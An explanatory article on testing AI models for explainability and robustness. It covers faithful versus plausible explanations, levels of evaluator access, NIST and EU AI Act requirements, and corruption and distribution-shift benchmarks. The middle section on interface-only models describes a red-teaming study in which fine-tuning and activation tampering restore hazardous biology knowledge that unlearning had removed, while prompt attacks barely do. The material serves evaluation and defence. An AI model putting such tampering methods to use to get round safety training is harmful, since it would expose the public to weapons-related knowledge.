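# Evaluating the Explainability and Robustness of AI Models with Black-Box and White-Box Access

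## What explainability, robustness and model access mean

The explainability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is how far people can account for its outputs in terms they can check. Its robustness is how well its behaviour holds when its inputs or operating conditions change. A model can score well on tests without having either property. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. The model was accurate on the test images, but its accuracy would probably fall sharply in another hospital.

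An evaluator who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can run fewer tests of explainability and robustness than one who has the model's internal numbers, and can draw only weaker conclusions.

Two systems will serve as examples. The first is a classifier that uses facts in a loan application, such as income and existing debt, to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay. The second is an assistant built on a language model, a network trained to continue text. Its developer sells access only through a chat window and a programming interface, and has trained the assistant to refuse requests for help with biological weapons.

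### One loan application inside a small network

Both systems are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through layers of multiplication and addition. A toy loan classifier with invented numbers shows the parts. If an applicant earns £30,000 and owes £20,000, the inputs are 3 and 2, in units of £10,000.

The network has two intermediate units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative. The first subtracts debt from income: 3 − 2 = 1. The second subtracts half the income from the debt: 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The last step doubles the first result and subtracts the second: 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z = 1.5 into a probability of 0.82. The bank's cut-off is 0.75, so it approves the loan.

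The *weights* are the multipliers: 1 and −1 into one unit, −0.5 and 1 into the other, and 2 and −1 into the output. Training sets them, and they are the same for every applicant. Fine-tuning adjusts them through further training. Anyone with these six numbers and the layout can rebuild the classifier. A language model has billions of weights.

The *activations* are the intermediate results, here 1 and 0.5, and they differ from one applicant to the next. Each has an obvious meaning in the toy network, but nobody assigned the meanings in a large network, so researchers have to work them out.

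The *output probability* is the 0.82. A letter that says only "approved" leaves it out. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, but the chat window shows only the tokens the system picked.

A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes with each input or weight. For this applicant, the probability falls by about 0.45 per £10,000 of extra debt and rises by about 0.37 per £10,000 of extra income. An extra £1,000 of debt should therefore lower the probability to about 0.77, and rerunning the network with the new figure confirms this. An evaluator without gradients could estimate the same rates by changing each input slightly in turn. This is quick with two inputs but very slow with the hundred thousand pixel values of an image.

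### Robust in what behaviour, and to what change

The toy applicant would still get her loan if her debt were £1,000 higher. If it were £1,500 higher, the probability would be 0.74 and the bank would refuse her. We can't say whether the classifier is robust until we specify which behaviour should stay the same and under which change.

Freiesleben and Grote build this into their definition of robustness, in which a *target* T stays stable under changes to a *modifier* M, within a stated *domain* D of changes and up to a *tolerance* α. Formally, the distance between T and T | do(M = m) is at most α for every m in D, where do(M = m) means setting M to m. In the example, the target is the decision, the modifier is the debt and the tolerance is zero. The decision for this applicant is robust when the domain is £1,000 either way, but not when it is £1,500.

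A classifier that ignored debt would pass this test perfectly, but the bank would not want it. A more useful target would be the share of applicants whose repayment the model predicts correctly.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, similarly require a robustness claim to identify the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for passing. They add that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. For example, a bank might find that adding random errors to income figures barely changes its model's accuracy, but the model could still be misled by applicants who make small financial transactions to raise their credit scores.

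The claim also needs a *threat model* when the change comes from someone who wants the model to fail. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and may change, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goals. For the loan classifier, the attacker might be an applicant who wants an undeserved approval, can misstate her income but not her credit history, and knows nothing about the model except its past decisions. For the assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who wants weapons instructions and can type whatever he likes. If he can also fine-tune the model, the evaluation needs a different threat model and a different test. Attack success rates from the two tests are not directly comparable, a point that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, makes about attacks in general.

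Deliberately attacking a system can also reveal rare accidental failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. If a capable attacker searches for a failure and finds none, that is much better evidence of robustness than a million random trials without a failure.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

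Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, similarly distinguish an explanation's *faithfulness*, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its *plausibility*, or how convincing it is to people.

Suppose a full-sized loan classifier relies heavily on postcode, but the bank writes to a refused applicant that her debt was the reason. This explanation is plausible, because lenders do worry about debt, but it is unfaithful if her score would have been just as low without the debt. In that case, she could spend a year paying off the debt and be refused again. Conversely, the toy network's six weights are a complete and faithful account of it, but few applicants would learn anything from them.

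Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. They also rule out asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to rate it would not need the explanation.

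Explanations that help users make better decisions are not necessarily faithful either. The same authors imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

The assistant makes the confusion easier because it writes its own explanations in fluent prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests a possible cause, though only as a conjecture: the objectives of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a training stage that rewards answers people prefer, could be at odds with faithful self-explanation. The paper also notes that researchers have no agreed metric for faithfulness.

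Even when researchers can inspect every weight of a network, they cannot directly see its reasoning in a form they could compare with an explanation, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Because any explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong for some inputs, Jacovi and Goldberg would judge whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

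### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) defines terms for the kinds of access an evaluator can have. It takes "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing and adds two more.

- *Black-box access*: the evaluator can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. For the loan classifier this means submitting made-up applications and collecting the decisions.
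- *Grey-box access*: the evaluator also sees some internal information, such as the 0.82 behind an approval, or selected activations.
- *De facto white-box access*: the evaluator can run any white-box analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights.
- *White-box access*: the evaluator has full access to weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model.
- *Outside-the-box access*: the evaluator sees information about development and deployment, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

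The table condenses the one in which Casper and colleagues match techniques to access.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets; hand-written attacks; attacks carried over from another model; search without gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
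| Attacks guided by gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks on activations; study of internal mechanisms | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of data, code and development methods | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Outside-the-box access covers different material from the other levels and can accompany any of them, so it does not rank above white-box access. The "No" entries in its column mean only that documents alone do not let anyone run the model. Documents can still help an auditor decide what to test. If they show that the loan classifier was trained on data from borrowers in one region, the auditor knows where to look for errors before submitting any applications.

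The grey-box column covers only one common form of grey-box access, access to output probabilities. An evaluator who receives activations instead could do some of the internal work that the table rules out. Usage also varies between authors, and Carlini and colleagues treat predicted probabilities as a degree of black-box access. It seems most sensible to count a probability as an output if the product displays it and as internal information if the product hides it, but an evaluation should state exactly what the evaluator received.

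### Evaluator, attacker and user

"Black-box" can describe the access that an evaluator, an attacker or a user has, and these often differ for the same system. An auditor may have the loan classifier's weights, while a dishonest applicant sees only decisions and a loan officer sees a score with a list of reasons. With the assistant, an attacker may have more access than an outside evaluator, if the attacker has stolen the weights and the evaluator can use only the interface.

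Part of the confusion arises because papers use "black-box" and "white-box" to mean different things. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the terms by what an attacker knows. Its white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model's architecture and settings. Casper and colleagues do not count training data as part of white-box access, so an evaluator with complete white-box access under their definition could know less than NIST's white-box attacker.

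An evaluation misleads most when attackers can do more to the model than the evaluator did. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, but a test that uses only prompts does not measure how the model behaves after fine-tuning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Meta's attack testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly did not include attempts to alter the models themselves.

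The cautious choice is to give the evaluator more access than the expected attacker has. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing became the most common setting in robustness research because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. Security engineers have an older reason in *Kerckhoffs' principle*, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets if they are easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract them by querying the system. Unlike an encryption key, a large model's weights hardly meet the first condition, because replacing them means training the model again.

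### Why test an interface-only model with its weights

One reason to test the assistant by altering its weights, even though customers cannot do so, is that an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Che and colleagues observe that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that prompting uncovers is therefore a lower bound on the worst that the model could produce.

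Their experiment shows how loose that bound can be. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion weights. They applied eight methods of *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case hazardous biology. Including one version from another team, they had 65 models. They attacked each model in eleven ways, five that searched for effective prompts and six that tampered with activations or weights.

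The unlearning method with the best overall score cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 0.70 to 0.26, about what guessing among four options would give. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 0.28, so an evaluator who tried only prompt attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied attacks that it kept secret from the rest of the team, and the stronger fine-tuning attack matched or beat those on 60 models.

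Fine-tuning is unlikely to have simply taught the biology again, because it used at most 128 examples and 16 steps of training, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. However, success by fine-tuning does not prove that any prompt would do the same, so the test may overstate the danger from ordinary customers. Che and colleagues accept this as a margin of safety, like designing a building for several times its expected load. Their evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests, because all 65 descend from the same small one.

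Interface-only status may not last, either. Weights can leak, and some developers sell fine-tuning through their interfaces.

Greater access to the loan classifier helps partly by making its decisions easier to explain. An evaluator who can only query the model has to vary the inputs and watch the outputs, and Casper and colleagues report that such methods often fail to identify which features caused a decision. Gradients and activations provide further ways to check. Casper and colleagues conclude that higher levels of scrutiny call for more than black-box access, while companies have lobbied to keep auditors' access narrow.

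A model's weights are only part of a product. The assistant's developer may also screen prompts and answers with separate filters, and a customer who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it. White-box access lets an evaluator test the model without the filters. To support a claim about the robustness of the whole assistant, the evaluator also has to test it with the filters in place, as customers use it.

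## What risk frameworks ask evaluators to measure

Governments and standards bodies ask developers to test how robust their AI systems are and to explain the outputs. They seldom specify which test to use or what result is good enough, so developers mostly decide for themselves.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size and sector. The *Measure* chapter of its companion playbook suggests actions for each of the framework's items on testing. Four of these items relate to robustness and explainability.

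In Measure 2.5, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before deployment, and to document how far the results hold outside the conditions in which they developed it. It suggests checking *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a bank may want to know who will repay a five-year loan, but have trained its classifier to predict who misses no payments in the first year. NIST also suggests reporting confidence intervals and logging attempts to use the system outside its valid range. Its advice on robustness in this measure is a single line, "Establish or identify, and document robustness measures", with no examples.

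Under Measure 2.6, which covers safety, the organisation should show that the remaining risk is within its own risk tolerance and that the system fails safely when operating beyond its limits. The loan classifier might do this by passing any application with a missing income to a loan officer. The suggested tests include heavy load, gradual changes in the data, conditions like those behind past incidents, and *chaos engineering*, in which engineers deliberately disrupt a system to see how it responds.

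Measure 2.7 covers security and resilience. NIST describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. The security concerns include corrupted training data, model theft, and *adversarial examples*, which are inputs an attacker has altered to cause errors. NIST recommends red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, and metrics such as how long they take to bypass a safeguard. It does not specify how much the testers should know about the model or whether they should have its weights.

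Robustness is not a separate item in this scheme. An evaluator who alters income figures is working mainly under 2.5 if the changes imitate typing errors, and under 2.7 if they are meant to win an undeserved loan.

Measure 2.9 covers explanation. Where they are available, NIST prefers models simple enough to explain directly, such as decision trees. For other models, it recommends using several explanation methods and warns that explanations may not accurately summarise a complex system. Evaluators should therefore test explanations for fidelity (close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness), consistency, and resistance to manipulation. They should also ask users whether they understand the explanations, though NIST again sets no pass mark for any of these checks.

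The playbook elsewhere tells organisations to define acceptable limits themselves and to justify any risk they leave unmeasured. Limits have to depend on the application, since an error rate that is acceptable for a film recommender would be unacceptable for a surgical robot. But a bank that sets its own limits can choose ones its model already meets, unless it must commit to them before testing. NIST also asks whether independent third parties can audit the system, but doesn't specify what access they should get.

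NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision was still in progress in August 2026, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), and NIST plans to update the playbook afterwards. Most of the advice under these four items has little to do with those subjects, though the suggestion under 2.9 to report errors by demographic group could change.

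NIST has moved further towards tailor-made tests. In August, it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), in which TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft taxonomy of attacks, with comments due by 18 December. The taxonomy classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it could help evaluators write a threat model, though it concentrates on systems that act autonomously.

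Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes guidance that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners in November. ("Super intelligence" means AI, a usage the law firm traces to an executive order.) The guidance scales controls to the consequences of a failure rather than to the complexity of the technology. It targets generative and autonomous systems, so it would apply to a bank's customer-service assistant, while earlier guidance covers traditional models such as the loan classifier.

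### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. Its strictest requirements for systems on the market apply to "high-risk" uses. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, so the requirements would cover the loan classifier. A general-purpose assistant falls under separate rules unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that perform consistently throughout their life. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training. The article's cybersecurity provisions cover adversarial examples and corrupted training data.

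*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that these provisions contain no parameters, metrics or thresholds. To help fill this gap, the Act has the European Commission encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. Without such measures, a provider could struggle to tell whether it complies, yet Owotogbe and colleagues give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

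Two other articles deal with explanation, each for a different audience. Article 13 protects the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. If the bank bought its classifier from a software company, the company would have to make it transparent enough for the bank to interpret the scores and use them properly. The instructions must include the levels of accuracy and robustness found in testing and, where applicable, information that helps to explain outputs.

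If the bank refuses an applicant on the basis of the score, Article 86 gives her the right to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and if other EU law does not already provide the same right.

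Neither article provides a test of whether an explanation is faithful. A court might well read faithfulness into Article 86, since an explanation that named the wrong reason would hardly be meaningful. The bank would still have to work out how to show that its explanations are faithful.

The requirements in Articles 13 and 15 were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

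### The standards meant to supply the detail

The EU intends *harmonised standards* to turn these general duties into technical specifications. Providers do not have to follow them but have a strong incentive to do so. According to the European Commission, if a system complies with a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements and bear the burden of showing otherwise.

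The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. Explainability has no area of its own; the closest is transparency and information for users. The standards were originally due in April 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that EN 18286, a standard on quality management, was approved in June 2026. The Commission still had to list it in the Official Journal.

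The robustness standard is further behind. The German standards institute DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, as a draft due for publication in January 2027. Even after CEN and CENELEC approve a final version, the Commission has to check it against the Act before listing it, so the bank cannot yet use it to gain the presumption of compliance.

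An international series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks. As of November 2025, according to Tamponi and colleagues, its first part was the only international document on robustness that the EU had adopted. It is an overview of three kinds of method:

- statistical methods, which measure how far performance drops from a reference level
- formal methods, which prove a property under restrictive assumptions
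- empirical methods, which rely on experiments and expert judgement

The second part covers formal methods in more detail, but the European bodies had not adopted it. A planned third part should cover attacks and changes in the data.

The first part defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet this definition if it were taken literally. Freiesleben and Grote's definition avoids this problem by specifying a domain of changes to consider and a tolerance for their effects.

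In 2025, ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification that describes methods for explaining AI systems and matches them to the purposes of developers, users, policymakers and others. It gives guidance on choosing a method but does not set a pass/fail test for explanations.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a NIST report by Phillips and colleagues, comes closer to a list of things to check. Under its principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs; the intended audience should be able to understand those reasons; the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output; and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. The third principle in effect requires faithfulness. The report is final, but following it is voluntary, and evaluators choose their own measures.

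### How specific a standard can be

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a general standard could settle which changes to test, which metric to use and where to set the threshold. They compare two studies of image classifiers that detect disease. Both studies used the same broad type of neural network and measured how well the model separated diseased from healthy cases before and after a change.

The tests otherwise differed enough that a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The first study, on kidney cancer, treated deliberate manipulation of the images as a plausible threat and ran six attacks at three strengths each. The second, on tuberculosis, trained its model on chest X-rays from a hospital in China and tested it on X-rays from the United States.

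The choice of metric also depends on the use. A filter that selects safe videos for children should let very few harmful ones through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop might accept many false alarms from a detection system that misses few shoplifters. A lender has to weigh unpaid loans against refusing people who would have repaid.

The EU's own instructions differ on how far standards should be tailored to particular uses. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across sectors but are prescriptive enough to guide particular uses. The formal request to the standards bodies also allows specifications for particular domains. Where standards can't cover every use, it calls for at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing between them. Tamponi and colleagues propose a general standard with domain-specific ones beneath it,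 and a public collection of methods that developers can add to between official updates. Their proposal would narrow the choice of tests, but somebody would still have to decide how many wrongly refused borrowers are acceptable.

Owotogbe and colleagues looked for requirements that any robustness audit should meet. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them, such as stating the audit's scope and repeating the audit when the system changes. Another requirement is that audit policies should specify which data, documents, code and logs the auditor receives, and whether the auditor has black-box, white-box or outside-the-box access.

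They then asked practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. About 81% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's standard for strong support, which was a median of at least 4 with at least 75% agreement. In their comments, two respondents raised the risks of depending on outside suppliers, so the team added a 44th requirement that auditors should state how limited access to those suppliers' components restricts the audit's conclusions.

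The survey is reasonable evidence that people with relevant experience find the list sensible and fairly complete, but its percentages are harder to generalise. The team selected 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn. Only 143 replied, and all 5,504 ratings come from the 128 who gave usable answers. People who care about robustness audits were probably more likely to reply.

Respondents could also agree easily, because they rated each requirement separately and did not have to choose between them. Someone can agree that audits should use standard metrics without agreeing on any particular metric. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the requirements in real audits, so the study does not show whether audits that follow the requirements find more failures. Some of the requirements are also as vague as the law, such as the one that a model's behaviour be explainable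 "enough to support the audit".

### A testable claim about robustness

To test whether the loan classifier has an "appropriate" level of robustness, the bank has to replace "appropriate" with a claim that a test could show to be false. The parts of a robustness claim that Owotogbe and colleagues set out are a good start. If the bank also states what access the test needs, readers can see who could check the claim. The table gives one claim about robustness and one about an explanation, both with invented figures.

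| Part | Robustness of decisions | Accuracy of refusal letters |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 4 of the classifier, with an approval cut-off of 0.75 | The main reason given in letters about version 4's refusals |
| Behaviour | The applicant gets the same decision | The letter names the factor with the largest effect on the probability |
| Change | Raise or lower stated income by 2.5% or 5%, leaving everything else alone | Replace each factor in turn with its median among approved applicants |
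| Metric | Share of applicants whose decision changes in at least one of the four tests | Share of letters that name the right factor |
| Threshold | At most 2% | At least 95% |
| Access needed | Black-box, plus a random sample of real applications | Output probabilities, plus the applications and letters |

To test the first claim, an evaluator could randomly sample 10,000 of last year's applications and submit each one five times, once unchanged and once with each of the four altered incomes. If the decision changed for 150 applicants, or 1.5%, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 1.8%, so the result would support the claim. If it changed for 15 of 1,000 applicants, the rate would be the same, but the interval would extend to about 2.5%, and the evaluator could not rule out a failure.

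The queries need only black-box access, but made-up applications would not show how often real applicants are affected. To measure that, the evaluator also needs some of the bank's records, a form of outside-the-box access.

With more access, an evaluator could make a stronger claim. For example, the toy network approves the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000, and it still approves her if her income is 5% lower. An evaluator who sees only decisions learns nothing more. An evaluator who sees the probability finds that it has dropped from 0.82 to 0.755, barely above the cut-off. An evaluator who has the weights can calculate that the decision changes at an income of about £28,400, just over 5% below the original, and that no income within 5% would lead to a refusal. The four tests in the table cannot rule out a changed decision between the incomes they try, at least for a large network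 whose probability may not rise steadily with income.

The bank has to choose the 5% and 2% figures. It could base the 5% on a comparison of stated incomes with payslips, which would show how large honest mistakes usually are. The 2% is a judgement about what share of applicants can acceptably get a different answer because of such a mistake. If the bank writes both figures down before the test, a regulator or an applicant can dispute them, and the bank cannot adjust them to fit the result.

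Even if the claim holds, it does not cover an applicant who tries one income after another until the model approves her. That case would need a separate claim with a threat model. The claim also does not cover whether the model's decisions are right.

To support a claim about accuracy, an evaluator would have to compare predictions with repayments, but the bank knows about repayments only for people it lent to. Even with every model weight and every record, the evaluator would not know whether the people the bank refused would have repaid.

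### A testable claim about an explanation

The second claim in the table makes part of Article 86 testable. If a letter gives debt as the main reason for a refusal, the evaluator replaces the applicant's debt with the median among approved applicants and records how much the probability of approval rises. The evaluator then restores the original debt and repeats the test with income and each of the other factors, one at a time. The stated reason is correct if replacing the debt produced the largest rise.

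The choice of replacement value can change which input appears to be the main reason for a decision. Suppose the toy network gives an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £21,500 a probability of 0.74, and refuses her. Cutting her debt to £10,000 raises the probability to 0.982, while raising her income to £40,000 gives 0.972, so debt appears to be the main reason. But if the replacement income were £45,000, the probability would be 0.991 and income would be the main reason. Neither answer is a mistake, so the claim has to fix the replacement values in advance. Otherwise, the bank could choose values that support the reasons in its letters.

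An evaluator who sees only decisions could test the weaker claim that replacing the named factor would reverse the refusal. This test would not identify the main reason if replacing either of two factors would reverse the refusal, as in the example. Because the test changes one factor at a time, it can also miss reasons that depend on a combination of factors.

The claim that the letters are clear is separate, because it is about their readers. The bank could test it by asking applicants who have read their letters which of several changes would have helped them most, and requiring that at least 80% answer correctly. This test needs no further access to the model.

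Article 86 also entitles the applicant to an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure. An evaluator cannot determine that role from the weights, because it depends on how loan officers use the classifier's output. If they overturn a third of its refusals, its role is quite different than if they confirm every refusal without review. NIST suggests keeping statistics on how often staff override a system, and an outside evaluator would need those statistics to check what the bank tells its applicants.

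## Measuring performance under ordinary changes to inputs

Most changes to a model's inputs come from ordinary events rather than attacks, such as when a camera is out of focus, a hospital buys a new scanner, a bank starts lending in another region, or a customer words a question unusually. To measure robustness to such changes, an evaluator compares the model's performance with and without them. This requires only black-box access and a set of test cases with known answers. Interpreting the result may also require training records or access to the model's internals.

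### Corrupted photographs

For years, the standard test of this kind for image classifiers was ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They wrote programs that damage each image in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
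- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of every image. Most of the corruptions imitate flaws found in real photographs. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly.

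The scoring has to allow for some corruptions being harder than others, since fog often hides more of an object than extra brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a reference model, a 2012 network called AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and R(s, c) is the reference model's, the *corruption error* is:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [R(1, c) + R(2, c) + … + R(5, c)]

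The table gives invented error rates for fog.

| | Clean images | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Sum over severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 165 |
| Reference | 45% | 50% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 330 |

The corruption error is 165/330 = 0.50, usually reported as 50. The model makes half as many errors in fog as the reference model. The average over all 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. A lower mCE is better, and the reference model scores 100.

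A model can get a good mCE by being accurate on clean images. To measure how much corruption worsens a model's performance, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract its clean error rate from its error rate at each severity, add up the differences, and divide by the same total for the reference model. In the example, fog adds a total of 90 percentage points to the model's error rates and 105 to the reference model's, so the *relative* corruption error is 90/105, or about 86%. The model is far more accurate in fog than the reference model, but its error rate rises almost as much.

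Real models showed a similar pattern in 2019. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an mCE of 76.7. Its error rate on clean images was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. But the relative scores hardly changed from AlexNet to the ResNets, and if anything got worse.

Because the mCE is an average, it can hide a failure on one corruption, so someone choosing a model for traffic cameras in a snowy country should look at the score for snow. The mCE also does not measure how a model performs under the worst small change an attacker could find, because finding that change takes a deliberate search.

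### Why corruption scores have improved

Image models now do far better on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for its image model with a simple classifier trained on top. Comparisons between papers are rough because research teams have prepared the images slightly differently, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

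Some of the improvement may come from training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the test corruptions because they wanted to know how models perform on unfamiliar damage. Many models now train on huge collections of web images, and in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images in one such collection with the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C. A model trained on those images may do well on the test because the corruptions are familiar.

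Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, they fine-tuned one model on about 336,000 of them. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers, and stayed above 99% on clean images. Training on a distortion can therefore raise a score a great deal, but it probably does not explain all the progress, because the best models without this extra training roughly matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

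Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran a similar test in *VLM-RobustBench* on 11 open *vision-language models*, which answer questions about images. They used 49 kinds of change, most at three severities, for 133 settings in total. On the MMBench question set, mild glass blur lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Flipping the image upside down lowered it by 10.3 points. An evaluator who tested only changes that look severe to people would have missed some of the worst failures.

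They also asked the questions without the images. The images raised average accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of professional-level knowledge. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had slightly higher average accuracy when the images were damaged. It looks robust largely because it makes little use of the images, which raised its MMMU-Pro accuracy by just 7.1 points.

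Saxena and colleagues also calculate an mCE, but they use a different reference model for each set of questions. Their best score on MMBench, 62.9, is therefore not comparable with the 19.6 for DINOv3.

### New hospitals, regions and users

ImageNet-C applies one kind of change to each image. But when a model moves to a new hospital, the patients, the stains on the tissue slides and the scanners may all change at once. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets to test models under changes of this kind, called *distribution shifts*. Most examples carry a label for their source, such as a hospital, country or user.

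For some datasets, Koh and colleagues train a model on certain sources and test it on others, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. For other datasets, the same groups appear in training and testing, and they score the model by its performance on the group where it does worst. Some datasets combine the two designs. The table shows half of the results.

| Task | Shift | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
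|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | New countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Identifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst result among demographic groups mentioned | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Predicting star ratings from product reviews | New users, 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |

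The score a model would get without the shift is hard to determine. If a model trained on photographs of European wheat fields does worse on North American ones, the shift may have caused the drop, or the North American photographs may be harder, perhaps because the plants grow closer together. To tell these apart, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included photographs from the test countries, and tested both models on photographs from those countries. The second model scored 63.3%, which was 13.7 points above the first, so the photographs were not too hard and most of the gap is probably due to the shift.

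The tumour result is less clear because the 93.2% is for images from the training hospitals, so some of the gap may reflect harder slides at the new hospital. The score at the new hospital also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

An outside evaluator can measure a drop like this by querying the finished model, but needs the training data to build the second model. If the bank wanted to lend in a new region, for example, an auditor with only black-box access could find that predictions were worse there, but could not tell whether the classifier was poorly suited to the region or repayment there was harder to predict.

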